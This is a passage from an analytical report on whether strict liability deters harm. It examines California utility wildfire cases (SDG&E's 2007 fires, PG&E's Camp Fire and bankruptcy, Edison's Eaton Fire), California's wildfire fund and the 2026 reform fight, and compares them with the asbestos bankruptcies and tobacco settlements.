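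The California Public Utilities Commission's judges replied that inverse condemnation was irrelevant to the request, because their job was to decide whether SDG&E had been prudent. In a later order, the commission added that charging customers for imprudent management would be unlawful. This answers the complaint in SDG&E's case. A prudent utility could still have asked its customers to pay.

The utilities have a stronger case when nobody was at fault, as with the bird in *Pacific Bell*. Some people with no stake in their profits agree. The Public Advocates Office, the state agency that represents utility customers, argues in *Ratepayer Impacts of Strict Liability and Inverse Condemnation* (2023) that strict liability has made customers the insurers of wildfire damage, which burdens those with low incomes the most. It recommends making utilities liable only when they have acted imprudently.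 In 2026 the California Earthquake Authority, a public insurer, recommended that the state stop applying inverse condemnation to utilities. Legal Planet's *$75k and a Dead Bird* takes no side on that proposal but asks who would pay for the damage if utilities did not. It does argue that the doctrine probably distorts spending by leading utilities to concentrate on preventing fires from their own equipment, which causes only a minority of the state's wildfires.

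A rule based on fault would still have made PG&E liable for the Camp Fire, since the company admitted to criminal negligence. It would mainly have made the case harder for homeowners to prove. Prosecutors needed a grand jury that sat for a year, heard nearly 100 witnesses and reviewed about 1,600 exhibits. PG&E had no record of who made the hook, what kind of metal it was or when anyone had last examined it. Under inverse condemnation, a homeowner needed only the finding that PG&E's line had started the fire. The Public Advocates Office proposes to make fault easier to prove by requiring state investigators to report whether the utility had acted prudently. That would work only if the investigators could reconstruct decades of maintenance decisions after every large fire.

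## Did utilities act once they had paid for a fire?

California's utilities took many more precautions after their own fires, but they learned much less from each other's. PG&E and San Diego Gas and Electric (SDG&E) had the same regulator and the same strict liability for property damage. In 2008, SDG&E began adopting precautions that PG&E adopted only about ten years later. The obvious difference was that SDG&E's lines had just started fires that destroyed more than 1,300 homes. This comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment in the three cases, although the two companies also differed in other ways.

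### San Diego's fires in 2007

SDG&E's equipment started three fires in October 2007, during the dry Santa Ana winds. Two wires on a transmission line touched and started the Witch Fire, which destroyed 1,141 homes. A lower-voltage line touched a communications company's wire and started the Guejito Fire, and a sycamore branch hit another line and started the Rice Fire. Two people died. SDG&E faced 2,500 lawsuits and settled most of them for $2.4 billion, according to KPBS.

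In *ORA Prepared Testimony*, Stannik (2016) judged SDG&E imprudent in all three cases. He was testifying for the Office of Ratepayer Advocates, which represented utility customers before the commission. The line that started the Witch Fire had tripped only nine times in the previous 24 years. On the day of the fire, it tripped at 8:53 a.m., 11:22 a.m. and 12:23 p.m., and a pilot reported the fire six minutes after the third trip. Until 1:59 p.m., SDG&E left on the line's automatic reclosers, which restore power after a fault without anyone checking the line. The company cut the power only after a fourth trip at 3:25 p.m. Stannik blamed the Guejito Fire partly on poor inspections and the Rice Fire on late tree trimming. He also found that SDG&E had destroyed large pieces of the sycamore before anyone could test them.

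SDG&E replied that it had run its system prudently in extreme and unprecedented conditions. A federal regulator, ruling on the costs under its authority, found that the company had acted reasonably. The state commission disagreed and in 2017 refused to let SDG&E pass costs on to customers. SDG&E's own later testimony partly supports Stannik. *Supplemental Rebuttal Testimony of Jonathan Woldemariam* (2026) says that drone inspections might have prevented the Guejito and Rice fires.

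If Stannik was right, SDG&E in 2007 was much like PG&E in 2018, and eight years of strict liability had not made it inspect its lines properly or trim its trees on time. So it is hard to explain what SDG&E did next by saying it had always been more careful than PG&E.

### What SDG&E changed

SDG&E hired its first meteorologist in about 2008 and began strengthening its lines in 2008 and 2009 (Raftery, 2025, *SDG&E Investment Since 2007 Has Reduced Wildfire Risk*). It built a network of weather stations, developed an index of daily fire danger and replaced wooden poles with steel ones. Associated Press (2019) put the cost at $1.5 billion over a decade. InsuranceNewsNet reported that the company had installed 14,000 steel poles and 177 weather stations by the time it filed its first legally required wildfire plan in 2019.

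In 2008 SDG&E also asked to shut off power to some rural areas in dangerous winds. The commission refused in 2009 but allowed such shutoffs from 2012. SDG&E began using them in 2013, despite what its chief operating officer, Caroline Winn, called "fierce opposition from the public."

The table compares these dates with PG&E's, which come mostly from a timeline that PG&E gave to Oregon legislators.

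| Precaution | SDG&E | PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Network of weather stations | Built in the decade after 2007 | Launched in 2018 |
| Power shutoffs in dangerous winds | Requested in 2008, used from 2013 | Announced in 2018 |
| Policy of turning reclosers off in fire season | In place by 2017 | Not in place in 2017 |

Some of this spending would have benefited SDG&E even without the threat of lawsuits, because utilities earn a profit on capital investments such as steel poles and buried lines. But shutting off power earns nothing and angers customers, and SDG&E asked for permission to do it years before any regulator wanted it. That request is the best evidence that the fires had changed the company's goals.

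It is less clear that paying for the fires caused the change. SDG&E started its program about a decade before it learned that its shareholders would bear $379 million of the cost. Until then it hoped that customers would pay, and it had joined PG&E and Edison in requesting an account that would let the utilities collect uninsured fire costs from them in future. The commission rejected the request in December 2012, objecting that the account exposed customers to "limitless potential liability" and gave managers no incentive to prevent fires.

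Winn emphasized other reasons. She had to evacuate her own home in 2007, some employees lost theirs, and she said that preventing fires became a "rallying call" inside the company. An executive has good reason to describe her company's motives this way. But the lawsuits and the shock of the fires came at the same time, and SDG&E's record doesn't show how much each influenced the company.

### How much does the fire record prove?

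Woldemariam testified in May 2026 that SDG&E had not ignited a catastrophic wildfire in almost 20 years. He was asking the commission to approve the program's costs, but credit rating agencies also praise the record. In December 2024 the company cut power to 51,000 customers during winds that reached 84 miles per hour. San Diego had no major wildfire that winter, while parts of Los Angeles burned.

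Catastrophic fires are so rare that this record is weaker evidence than it looks. Before 2007, San Diego power lines had last started a comparable fire in 1970, the Laguna Fire. If SDG&E had changed nothing and its lines had kept starting such a fire once every 37 years on average, it would still have had about a 60% chance of avoiding one from October 2007 to May 2026. The risk has probably grown since 1970, but even if the average interval had shortened to ten years, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 16%.

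The contrast with PG&E is also less striking after allowing for size. PG&E serves about 70,000 square miles and SDG&E about 4,100. A larger share of SDG&E's territory is dangerous, but PG&E has roughly 12 times as much high-risk land. If PG&E had catastrophic fires at San Diego's historical rate per square mile, it would have one about every three years. San Diego's winds are also easier to plan for. The Santa Anas are a well-known local pattern, so a utility can watch for them and shut off power to a limited area for a day or two. PG&E's largest fire, the Dixie Fire of 2021, began in July, outside the usual season for dangerous winds.

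The evidence that SDG&E took more precautions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those precautions worked. PG&E's later program provides better evidence of what works, because its lines start enough small fires for a count to be useful.

### PG&E after the Camp Fire

After the fires of 2017 and 2018, PG&E expanded its shutoffs, cleared more trees and inspected its equipment more closely. In October 2019 it cut off about 800,000 customers for roughly 48 hours. The consultancy Integral reports that Michael Wara, who studies energy policy at Stanford, estimated the cost of that outage at around $2.5 billion. PG&E pays for buildings burned in fires it causes, but generally not for what customers lose in a shutoff. Being liable only for fires could therefore lead it to shut off power too readily.

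PG&E's equipment kept starting destructive fires. According to the company's timeline, these fires damaged or destroyed 434 buildings in 2019, 231 in 2020 and 1,405 in 2021, with the Dixie Fire accounting for nearly all of the 2021 total. In 2021 PG&E added fast-trip settings, which make a line's protective equipment more sensitive on dangerous days, so that it cuts the power almost at once if a branch touches the wire, for example. It also announced that year that it would bury 10,000 miles of line.

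PG&E had cut its tree-trimming budget before the Camp Fire. Borden (2023), testifying for The Utility Reform Network, calculated that in 2021 the company spent 140% more on tree work than the commission had authorized. But PG&E recorded much of the extra spending in accounts that let it ask customers for the money later, so the spending did not necessarily reduce its profits.

PG&E also did not always spend the money where the danger was greatest. A court-appointed monitor found that the company had not started its extra tree clearance on its riskiest lines. Even after bankruptcy, liability had a clearer effect on how much PG&E spent than on where it spent the money.

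### Which of PG&E's measures worked?

*Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) used that mistake to measure what tree clearance achieves. A sensible utility clears its most dangerous lines first, so comparing cleared lines with uncleared ones is usually misleading. Because PG&E hadn't done this consistently, the three University of California researchers could compare cleared and uncleared lines that had started out equally dangerous.

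They studied 767 local circuits with 25,000 miles of line in high-risk areas, from 2015 to 2023. They counted only fires that began when vegetation touched a line, which accounted for 98% of the land burned by fires from PG&E's local lines. Using weather, terrain and fire data from 2015 to 2019, they trained a model to estimate each circuit's daily chance of starting a fire if PG&E had taken no new precautions. They then matched circuits where PG&E had cleared extra vegetation along at least half the line with equally risky ones where it had done so along less than a tenth. On dangerous days, the circuits with more clearing started 48% fewer fires, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 73%.

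By 2022 PG&E was using fast-trip settings on every high-risk circuit, so there were no high-risk circuits without them to use for comparison. A comparison of dangerous days before and after the change, adjusted for the other measures, showed that the settings reduced fires by 82%, with an interval of 67% to 90%. Without any of the new measures, PG&E's high-risk lines would have started 4.5 times as many vegetation fires in 2022 and 2023 as they did. Fast-trip settings accounted for about 80% of the reduction.

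The result for fast-trip settings is more reliable than the one for clearance. When the researchers matched each cleared circuit with one other circuit instead of two, the estimated benefit of clearance fell to 37% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for fast-trip settings rose to 96%. Because the comparison is over time, the fast-trip result could still reflect some other improvement that began around 2021, but that improvement would have to be very large.

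Fast-trip settings are also cheap. They cost PG&E about $150 million a year and cause about six million customer-hours of blackouts. If each customer-hour is valued at $10, roughly the study's average, the total is about $8,400 per mile each year. Extra tree clearance costs about $250,000 per mile, and the researchers assume that its benefit fades to nothing over ten years. That is $25,000 a year for an average reduction of 24% in fires on dangerous days, so a dollar spent on fast-trip settings prevents about ten times as many of these fires as a dollar spent on clearance. Wara's estimate for the 2019 shutoff implies a value of about $65 per customer-hour, at which the ratio would still be about four to one.

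Burying a line costs about $3 million per mile and almost eliminates the danger from trees for decades. Warner and colleagues rank burial well behind fast-trip settings but ahead of clearance on cost per building saved. They estimate that fast-trip settings and shutoffs together reduce risk as much as PG&E's 10,000 miles of burial would have without them, for about $30 billion less.

The utilities and their critics disagree about whether to compare measures by the number of ignitions they prevent per dollar. A California State Assembly committee paper recommends giving priority to the measures that prevent the most. Woldemariam objects that a spark on a paved street matters far less than one in windy brushland, and that burying lines has benefits that last for decades and reduces the need for shutoffs. Warner and colleagues partly address this objection by estimating the buildings lost as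 well as the fires started. But rare disasters are hard to model, and the Camp Fire alone accounts for two-thirds of the buildings destroyed by fires from PG&E's equipment in the period they studied. They also left out transmission lines, so their estimates don't cover failures like the worn hook that started the Camp Fire.

Liability and the profit it earns on capital both give PG&E reasons to prefer burying power lines, and customers pay for it. A column in The Japan Times (2024) reported that the burial program had helped raise average bills that year by about $380, or 16.5%. A utility that spent too little on needed precautions before a disaster may spend too much on the wrong ones afterward, because it faces liability and can pass its costs on to customers.

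Fast-trip settings rely largely on equipment that was already on the lines, so PG&E might have been able to try some version of them before the 2017 fires, several of which began when trees hit its wires. PG&E had been strictly liable for such fires since 1999, but it found its most effective precaution against them, the fast-trip settings, only after going through bankruptcy.

### Was it the payment or the new laws?

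California changed its safety laws while PG&E was facing its largest claims. A 2018 law strengthened the requirement that utilities write wildfire plans for the state to review. A second law, in July 2019, created a safety certificate that helps a utility draw on a state wildfire fund. To get one, a utility needs an approved plan, executive pay tied to safety and an outside assessment of its safety culture. SDG&E also reports to the state every quarter on what its board's safety committee has recommended (SDG&E, 2026). PG&E was also on criminal probation, and a federal judge and a monitor were watching its maintenance.

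These laws make it hard to say how much of the spending since 2019 is due to liability. SDG&E says it has invested nearly $6 billion in fire prevention over the past decade (SDG&E's *Wildfire Safety*). But Woldemariam defended some of that spending by saying the company's approved plan required it, and he cited a $27.3 million penalty against another utility, PacifiCorp, for not following its plan.

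The new rules were too lax at first to explain everything PG&E did. The state approved all three big utilities' plans in 2020 despite finding "serious deficiencies" in each, and did not conclude until February 2023 that PG&E had failed to substantially comply with its 2020 plan. PG&E had also announced its shutoffs before the first of the new plans took effect.

SDG&E's first few years after the fires provide a cleaner test. The commission did not order the company to write a fire prevention plan until 2012. By then, SDG&E had been hiring forecasters, strengthening lines and asking to use shutoffs for about four years. The fires and the claims that followed can explain why the company changed when it did, but strict liability cannot, because it had applied throughout.

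### Lawsuits and fines

Fines were too small to have had the same effect. SDG&E settled the state's investigations of the 2007 fires for $14.75 million, about 0.6% of what it paid to resolve private claims. A county supervisor called a slightly smaller tentative settlement "chump change" (Los Angeles Times' *SDG&E to pay the state $14.3 million after brush fires in 2007*). PG&E's criminal fine for the Camp Fire was $3.5 million. The commission later imposed a $1.9 billion penalty on the company, but by then it faced about $30 billion in claims.

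The commission also did not use small fines to correct problems early. From 2014 its staff could penalize utilities for violations found in routine audits, but by November 2021 they had never done so. This was because they reserved penalties for serious problems, which usually came to light after someone had been hurt or a building had burned.

Interviews with four specialists in California utility regulation suggest that liability from lawsuits influenced utilities much more than penalties did, but mainly once a utility had acknowledged a serious risk. The four included Wara and Melissa Semcer, a former deputy director of the state's wildfire safety office. The interviews also suggest that profit predicted most decisions better than concern for the public or for the company's reputation, especially at PG&E. Four people are a small sample, and some had worked on the rules they were assessing.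 Still, their account fits the timing, since liability had little effect at SDG&E before 2007 or at PG&E before 2017, and seems to have had much more afterwards.

### Did utilities learn from each other's fires?

A utility may have to acknowledge a risk before liability affects its behavior, and SDG&E's 2007 fires were not enough to make PG&E do so. PG&E backed SDG&E's request to charge customers but resisted many of the safety rules that the fires prompted.

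Turning off reclosers costs little, but SDG&E left one on during the Witch Fire. By 2017, SDG&E and Edison had policies of disabling reclosers in fire season. PG&E had no such policy, and its reclosers may have contributed to a fire that year that killed three people. PG&E began to copy SDG&E's methods in the late 2010s, after its own fires.

By 2023 Hawaiian Electric could look back on both SDG&E's claims and PG&E's bankruptcy, but it considered its islands less prone to catastrophic fire than California and decided not to use preventive shutoffs. In August 2023 its equipment started the fire that destroyed much of Lahaina, on Maui, and killed about 100 people. The case is only a partial test of whether utilities learn from a peer's liability, because Hawaii's courts had not clearly adopted California's rule and the company could have expected to owe less for the same fire. But it had also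 misjudged how likely a fire was, and a stricter rule would not necessarily have corrected that. Wara thinks utilities across the country have likewise taken too few precautions until they caused a catastrophic fire themselves.

Southern California Edison, by contrast, had already had a disaster of its own. Its lines started the Thomas Fire of 2017, which burned 281,893 acres, destroyed 1,063 buildings and killed two people. By January 2025, when the Eaton Fire burned through Altadena, near Los Angeles, Edison had a state-approved wildfire plan and a policy of shutting off power in high winds. According to LAist, the policy called for a shutoff at 60 miles per hour, and Edison said winds had reached 59 at the transmission line that may have started the fire.

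If that line did start the fire, Edison had adopted the right precaution but set the threshold for shutting off power too high. A utility can't learn where the threshold should be from having paid for one fire. It will always be under pressure to set it as high as it can defend, because a shutoff is certain to harm customers today, while the fire it is meant to prevent will probably not happen.

The Eaton Fire may also have led one utility to learn quickly from another, which is rare. One theory is that the fire began at an idle line that had unexpectedly become energized. About a year later, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Issues Approval of San Diego Gas and Electric's 2026-2028 Wildfire* (2026) praised SDG&E for evaluating the grounding of its own three idle transmission lines. SDG&E had already paid $2.4 billion for its own fires, and its regulator reviewed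 its precautions in detail.

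## Was the liability in these cases really uncapped?

No law limited what asbestos makers, cigarette companies or PG&E might owe, yet each found a way to pay less than victims might have claimed. Johns-Manville and PG&E used bankruptcy, while cigarette makers negotiated a settlement that their customers mostly pay for. Since 2019, California has also limited what utility shareholders can lose in most fires. Such limits weaken deterrence only if managers expect them beforehand. Asbestos executives in the 1940s barely expected to be liable, so they had no need to count on a limit. By 2018, however, PG&E had good reason to think the state would not let fire claims destroy it.

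### Asbestos: bankruptcy for companies that could still pay

Johns-Manville was solvent when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, with a net worth of about $1.1 billion. But a study it had commissioned forecast some 52,000 more asbestos claims. At about $40,000 each, they would cost around $2 billion, and recording that liability would have wiped out the company's net worth.

The filing stopped every lawsuit at once, and claimants waited six years for a reorganization plan to take effect. The plan created a trust that took over all present and future asbestos claims, and nobody could sue the company itself any longer. In return, the trust received insurance money, bonds, most of the company's stock and a share of its future profits. The old shareholders lost most of their stake. The trust ran short of cash within about two years because far more people claimed than forecast. From 1995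 it paid 10 cents for each dollar of a claim's value, and in 2001 it cut that to 5 cents.

In 1994 Congress wrote the arrangement into section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code. The section covers only asbestos. A court can send all future claims to a trust if at least 75% of the claimants who vote approve and someone has represented the people who are not yet ill. The trust must also own a majority of the voting shares in the company or its parent, or have the right to take them in certain circumstances.

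Shavell's model already assumes a limit under which owners can lose most of their company, and such a limit leaves some deterrence in place. Some wealthy companies have since tried to get the protection of section 524(g) while giving up much less, using a maneuver lawyers call the Texas two-step. The company splits in two under a Texas law and assigns its asbestos liability to one of the new companies, which then files for bankruptcy while the other continues the business. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building products, did this in 2017. Eight years later, the asbestos claims against its bankrupt offshoot were still on hold.

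Johnson & Johnson tried three times to resolve its talc claims by putting a subsidiary into bankruptcy. Tens of thousands of people say that asbestos in its talcum powder gave them cancer, which the company denies. The first subsidiary filed in 2021 with a promise of up to about $61.5 billion from the parent, and in January 2023 a federal appeals court threw the case out because a company with that much backing was not in financial distress. A judge dismissed the second attempt that July. In March 2025 another judge rejected the third, a plan worth roughly $8 billion, partly because of flaws in how claimants had voted. Johnson & Johnson then said it would go back to fighting the cases one by one, and it was still doing so at the start of 2026. In December 2025 a Baltimore jury awarded a single plaintiff about $1.5 billion, a verdict the company said it would appeal.

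Johnson & Johnson still faces open-ended liability because it is too rich to qualify for the limit. But a company planning its safety spending today could not be sure it would face the same liability, since the appeals court covering Georgia-Pacific's case has been more tolerant of the maneuver.

### Cigarettes: a settlement that smokers pay for

The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement ended the states' claims for the cost of treating sick smokers, but individual smokers could still sue. The companies' payments to the states have no end date, and the often-quoted $206 billion covers only the first 25 years.

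Each year's payment depends mainly on how many cigarettes the companies sell that year. It rises by inflation or 3%, whichever is greater, and falls almost in proportion to sales. If sales are half what they were in 1997, the payment falls by 49%. The companies divide the bill by current market share.

Because companies pay for each pack they sell, the settlement works like a tax on cigarettes. A company that owes a fixed sum for past harm can't recover it by raising prices, since it was presumably already charging the most profitable price, so its shareholders bear the loss. But a payment on each pack raises every company's costs, so they can all raise prices together, and most smokers are too addicted to stop buying. Within days of the settlement, the biggest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. States also made companies outside the agreement set aside similar sums per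 cigarette, to keep newcomers from undercutting the companies that had signed.

The charge gives companies a reason to sell fewer cigarettes but no reason to make them safer, because it is the same for a deadly cigarette as for a somewhat less deadly one. What a company pays also depends little on how it behaved in the past.

The settlement also gave the states an interest in keeping the industry solvent. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading buyers of "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond. The judge reduced it, and the Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict. Many states also passed laws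 limiting the bonds courts could demand.

Canada took longer to reach a tobacco settlement. Its three main cigarette companies sought protection from their creditors in March 2019, days after an appeals court upheld an award to Quebec smokers that interest had pushed above C$13 billion. Lawsuits stopped for six years while the companies kept selling cigarettes. In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a C$32.5 billion plan, most of it for the provinces. The companies pay about C$12.5 billion at the start and the rest out of future profits, over perhaps 20 years. Their foreign parents, which include British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International, are free of further Canadian claims. Because the later payments come from profits, they fall more on shareholders than the American payments do, but the provinces now also depend on the industry's continued sales.

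### PG&E's bankruptcy and the wildfire fund

PG&E's shareholders fared better in bankruptcy than Johns-Manville's. The company paid half of the $13.5 billion for victims in its own stock, which left the victims' trust with more than a fifth of the company. Existing shareholders kept a stake in PG&E, though a much smaller one. To satisfy the state, PG&E agreed not to charge customers for any of the roughly $25.5 billion it paid for the 2017 and 2018 fires, and to pay no dividend for three years, according to the University of San Diego.

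In July 2019, while PG&E was still in bankruptcy, California passed a law creating a $21 billion fund to pay claims from later fires started by utilities' equipment. Shareholders of the three big utilities provide about half, and customers provide the rest through a monthly charge on their bills. The law limited how much of the cost shareholders bear, but it did not limit what a utility owes victims, who can still sue under inverse condemnation and collect in full.

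Suppose Southern California Edison starts a fire that leads to $20 billion in claims. Edison's insurance covers about the first $1 billion, and the fund pays the rest. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether Edison acted reasonably. If Edison had a valid safety certificate, the commission presumes that it did, unless someone raises a serious doubt. In 2017, San Diego Gas and Electric had to prove that it had acted reasonably, so the presumption is a large change in the utilities' favor.

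If the commission finds that Edison acted reasonably, shareholders repay nothing. Otherwise, they repay the fund, but repayments over any three years are capped at 20% of the equity invested in the company's power lines and related equipment, or about $4 billion for Edison. The cap does not apply if the utility had no certificate or showed conscious or willful disregard for safety.

Under this rule, a careless fire that costs the fund $19 billion is no worse for Edison's shareholders than one that costs it $4 billion. In the earlier example, a company with only $4 billion to lose would save just $20 million a year from the $300 million precaution. The law therefore relies heavily on the conditions attached to the safety certificate.

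The protection depends on how much money is in the fund. The Eaton Fire of January 2025 killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings, and more than 11,000 households have sued Edison over it. In August 2026 the Los Angeles County Fire Department reported that Edison's equipment had started the fire, and a judge has scheduled trials to begin in January 2027, according to Carrier Management (2026). Edison denies wrongdoing. The claims could use up much or all of the fund's original $21 billion.

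California responded in September 2025 with Senate Bill 254, which added $18 billion to the system. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, shareholders and customers each provide half, but customers do not start paying until 2036. The law gave utilities the first chance to buy insurers' claims against them. It also stops the large utilities from earning a profit for shareholders on a further $6 billion of investment (Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2025). This could reduce bills and weaken the utilities' preference for capital projects over maintenance.

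In 2025 Idaho, Montana and Wyoming passed laws that shield a utility from many claims if it followed a state-approved wildfire plan. The details vary, but the victim generally has to overcome a presumption that the utility acted properly. This presumption can prevent the victim from collecting at all, whereas California's affects who bears the cost after the victim has collected. Utah lets its largest utility charge customers to build up a fire fund.

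### The 2026 fight over a real cap

Senate Bill 254 also ordered a study of who should pay for wildfires. The California Earthquake Authority, which administers the wildfire fund, published it in April 2026 as *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes*. The Authority warned that doing nothing would be costly and set out options for lawmakers. The options included ending inverse condemnation for utility fires, reducing the damages that utilities owe under other rules, and ending subrogation, in which an insurer that has paid a homeowner sues the utility to recover the money. Others would have the state insure part of the risk.

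The study also listed a confidential reporting system for utilities, with legal protection for those who use it. This could reduce the kind of misdeterrence that affected research at the cigarette companies.

In August Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a package that adopted some of these ideas. It would have stopped insurers from suing utilities and reduced what utilities paid to some victims. Fortune (2026) reported that a utility's chief executive would lose their bonus after a fire that did more than $1 billion of damage, and that shareholders could face fines of up to $10 million if the utility broke fire-prevention rules. The maximum fine is a tiny fraction of the claims from a large fire.

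*Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that insurers, fire survivors, plaintiffs' lawyers and local governments all objected to the proposal. Insurers warned that premiums could rise by as much as 50%. Newsom could not get enough votes, and on August 28 he and legislative leaders agreed on a much smaller bill, Senate Bill 492.

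| | Newsom's August plan | Senate Bill 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' suits against utilities | Banned | Still allowed, with insurers' lawyers limited to 10% of a settlement |
| What utilities owe victims | Less for some victims | No reduction |
| Executive bonuses | Chief executive loses bonus if damage exceeds $1 billion | No bonuses for senior executives if a fire damages or destroys 500 or more buildings |
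| Sale of fire claims to investors | Not a central feature | Banned |
| Outcome | Dropped for lack of votes | Died on September 1 without an Assembly vote |

The bonus rule in SB 492, which S&P Global (2026) described, would have been an unusual deterrent because it would have cost executives money personally. Most of the managers who cut PG&E's inspections never risked paying for the Camp Fire. But the rule would have applied only to executives in office when a fire happened, who may not be the ones who neglected the line. The bill would also have set up a faster way to pay survivors. LAist reported deadlines of 60 days to decide whether a claim was valid and another 30 to make an offer.

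Investors reacted badly to the compromise, and shares in PG&E and Edison's parent company fell by 20% or more on Monday, August 31. The next day the Assembly declined to vote, and the shares recovered part of the loss. Petersen and Smith (2026), in *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints*, called the bill's failure a win for the utilities, whose executives had asked lawmakers to do more. SB 492, including its bonus rule, did not become law.

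### PG&E's $2 billion deferral

On September 2, PG&E said it would cut its planned investment for 2027 by $2 billion, or about 15%, to $11.4 billion. Its chief executive, Patti Poppe, said open-ended fire liability makes raising money too expensive.

Part of this argument is sound. A utility borrows to build equipment and recovers the cost from customers over decades. Lenders who fear that a fire could bankrupt the company charge more interest, which customers end up paying. Munce and Palmer report in *PG&E says it will scale back planned work after California wildfire reforms* that Poppe put the extra interest at $600 million over two years, or about $55 a year for each of PG&E's roughly 5.5 million electricity customers. Investors also seem to respond to changes in the law. After SB 254 passed in 2025, S&P Global (2026) reported that its research unit had raised California's rating for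 utility investors, although strict liability remained.

But higher interest is also part of how liability is supposed to work. A company whose power lines are likely to burn down towns should pay more for capital than a safer company, and it can reduce that cost by preventing fires. Joy Chen, who leads a group of fire survivors, and Jamie Court, president of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, made this point when they said the utilities should solve the problem by stopping the fires. The incentive is weaker than it should be because customers pay the interest. It is also imprecise, since under inverse condemnation even a careful utility can owe billions.

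In *Watchdog Calls On CA Utility Commission For Order To Show Cause*, Consumer Watchdog's Court called the deferral a "capital strike," accusing PG&E of seeking a political result by withholding work that customers were already paying for. The group asked the commission to make PG&E do the work or return the money. KALW's *PG&E opposing wildfire liability costs* (2026) reports that Loretta Lynch, a former president of the commission, called it "bailout blackmail." PG&E replied in a message from Poppe that it spends nearly all the money it collects in rates on running and maintaining existing equipment, so it has to raise billions more each year to build anything new.

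Several facts support the charge of pressure. PG&E made the announcement the day after the bill died, before it had chosen which projects to delay. Poppe said that a special legislative session would make a "huge difference" and stressed the effect on housing, which California politicians care about a great deal. Edison faced the same law and also the Eaton claims, but had announced no similar cuts by then. The law was no harsher on September 2 than when PG&E planned to spend $13.4 billion.

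The direct saving also looks small. If PG&E's poor rating adds one percentage point to its interest rate, borrowing $2 billion less saves about $20 million a year of that extra interest.

PG&E's better argument is that borrowing less protects its credit rating. At the time, Fitch and Moody's rated PG&E at the lowest level of investment grade and S&P rated it one step below that, according to an article on Consumer Watchdog's website. A downgrade was a real risk, and it would have made all of PG&E's future borrowing more expensive. Fitch lowered its outlook for the company on September 16, citing the lack of progress in the legislature, according to *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says* (DiGangi, 2026). Michael Wara, the Stanford energy specialist, called the cuts a predictable result of rejecting reforms that the utilities had been counting on.

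Both explanations are probably partly right. A company in PG&E's position had a financial reason to borrow less and a political reason to announce the cut at once and emphasize housing. No one can establish its private motives from its public statements.

### Does the deferred work include fire safety?

Poppe told investors that PG&E's spending cuts would not change its safety and wildfire work, according to T&D World's *Absent Wildfire Reform, PG&E to Cut Capex by $2B in '27* (2026). The categories PG&E named for cuts are connections for new housing and renewable energy projects, technology upgrades, some charging stations for electric vehicles, and large new customers such as data centers beyond the first 1.8 gigawatts. In November, *No Bailout Blackmail* (Court and Nagy, 2026) put the number of customers facing delayed connections at 25,000. Even PG&E's critics have mostly complained about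 delayed construction. In December, a Northern California builder wrote in CalMatters' *While PG&E toys with lawmakers, its decision to delay work hurts California* (2026) that the delays had hit places trying to rebuild after fires that utilities caused.

The assurance rests almost entirely on PG&E's word, and the company also insisted before the Camp Fire that it put safety first. But PG&E would now find it harder to cut fire prevention quietly. The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved its fire plan for 2026 to 2028 in February (*Energy Safety Issues Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric's 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation*, 2026), and a utility that ignores its plan risks penalties and the loss of its safety certificate. An outside observer, Filsinger Energy Partners (2025), attends parts of PG&E's board meetings that deal with wildfire risk and inspects the company's work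 in the field.

PG&E has withdrawn its forecast of nearly $48 billion in spending for 2028 to 2030, and it has not said how much fire prevention that period will include.

If the assurance is true, open-ended liability led PG&E to cut investment that housing and clean energy depended on, which harmed people who had nothing to do with the fires. In judging liability as a deterrent, that harm has to be weighed against whatever safety it produces.

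### Did safety get worse after the limits?

PG&E's record since 2019 gives little sign that limiting shareholders' losses made the company careless. It started the Dixie Fire in 2021, two years after the law passed, but that year it also introduced its most effective precaution, fast-trip settings. By October 20, 2025, PG&E had recorded over 35% fewer reportable ignitions than in 2024, and fewer than in any year since it began counting in 2015, according to Poppe in MarketBeat's *Pacific Gas & Electric Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In September 2026 the company said it was in its fourth year without a major fire caused by its equipment.

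PG&E reported these figures itself, and they cannot isolate the effect of the limit because other things changed too. The law that limited shareholders' losses also tightened safety rules, and PG&E had just been through bankruptcy and a criminal conviction. Ignitions might have fallen faster without the limit.

Edison's record looks worse. Investigators blamed the Eaton Fire on electrical arcing on a transmission line that Edison had left standing but had not used since 1971. Despite the fire, Edison's profit rose from $1.3 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025, which Petersen and Smith credit partly to the 2019 protections. Those protections cannot explain Edison's original decision to leave the line in place, because it had already stood unused for 48 years when the law passed, under liability that was uncapped throughout and strict for the last two decades. At most, the law may have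 weakened Edison's reasons to reconsider, since shareholders who do so well in the year of a disaster have little to fear from the next one.

Asbestos and tobacco add little evidence. Johns-Manville gave up asbestos mainly after it filed for bankruptcy, but by then asbestos was hard to insure and even harder to sell. American cigarette sales fell by more than 60% between 1997 and 2022, and the price increases after the settlement were one of several causes. Cigarettes did not become noticeably safer.

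Three utilities in one state, with a handful of catastrophic fires among them, are far too few to measure the effect of a liability limit. Recent laws in other western states, most dating only from 2025, may eventually allow a better test if researchers compare ignitions and maintenance spending there with those in neighboring states that left liability unchanged.

### Could the companies have counted on a limit?

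A firm that expects a rescue behaves as if its liability were capped, even if no law caps it. An expected rescue can weaken deterrence more than bankruptcy does, because bankruptcy usually wipes out most of shareholders' stake in the firm, while a rescue preserves it.

Cigarette companies tried to buy a limit on their liability in 1997, before they had one. They agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years in a deal that would have banned class actions against them and punitive damages for past conduct, but Congress had to approve the deal and did not. The companies had spent decades defending themselves in court as if a large loss would ruin them, which suggests that they did not expect help at the time. States had a strong reason to protect the companies only after 1998, when they relied on the companies' payments.

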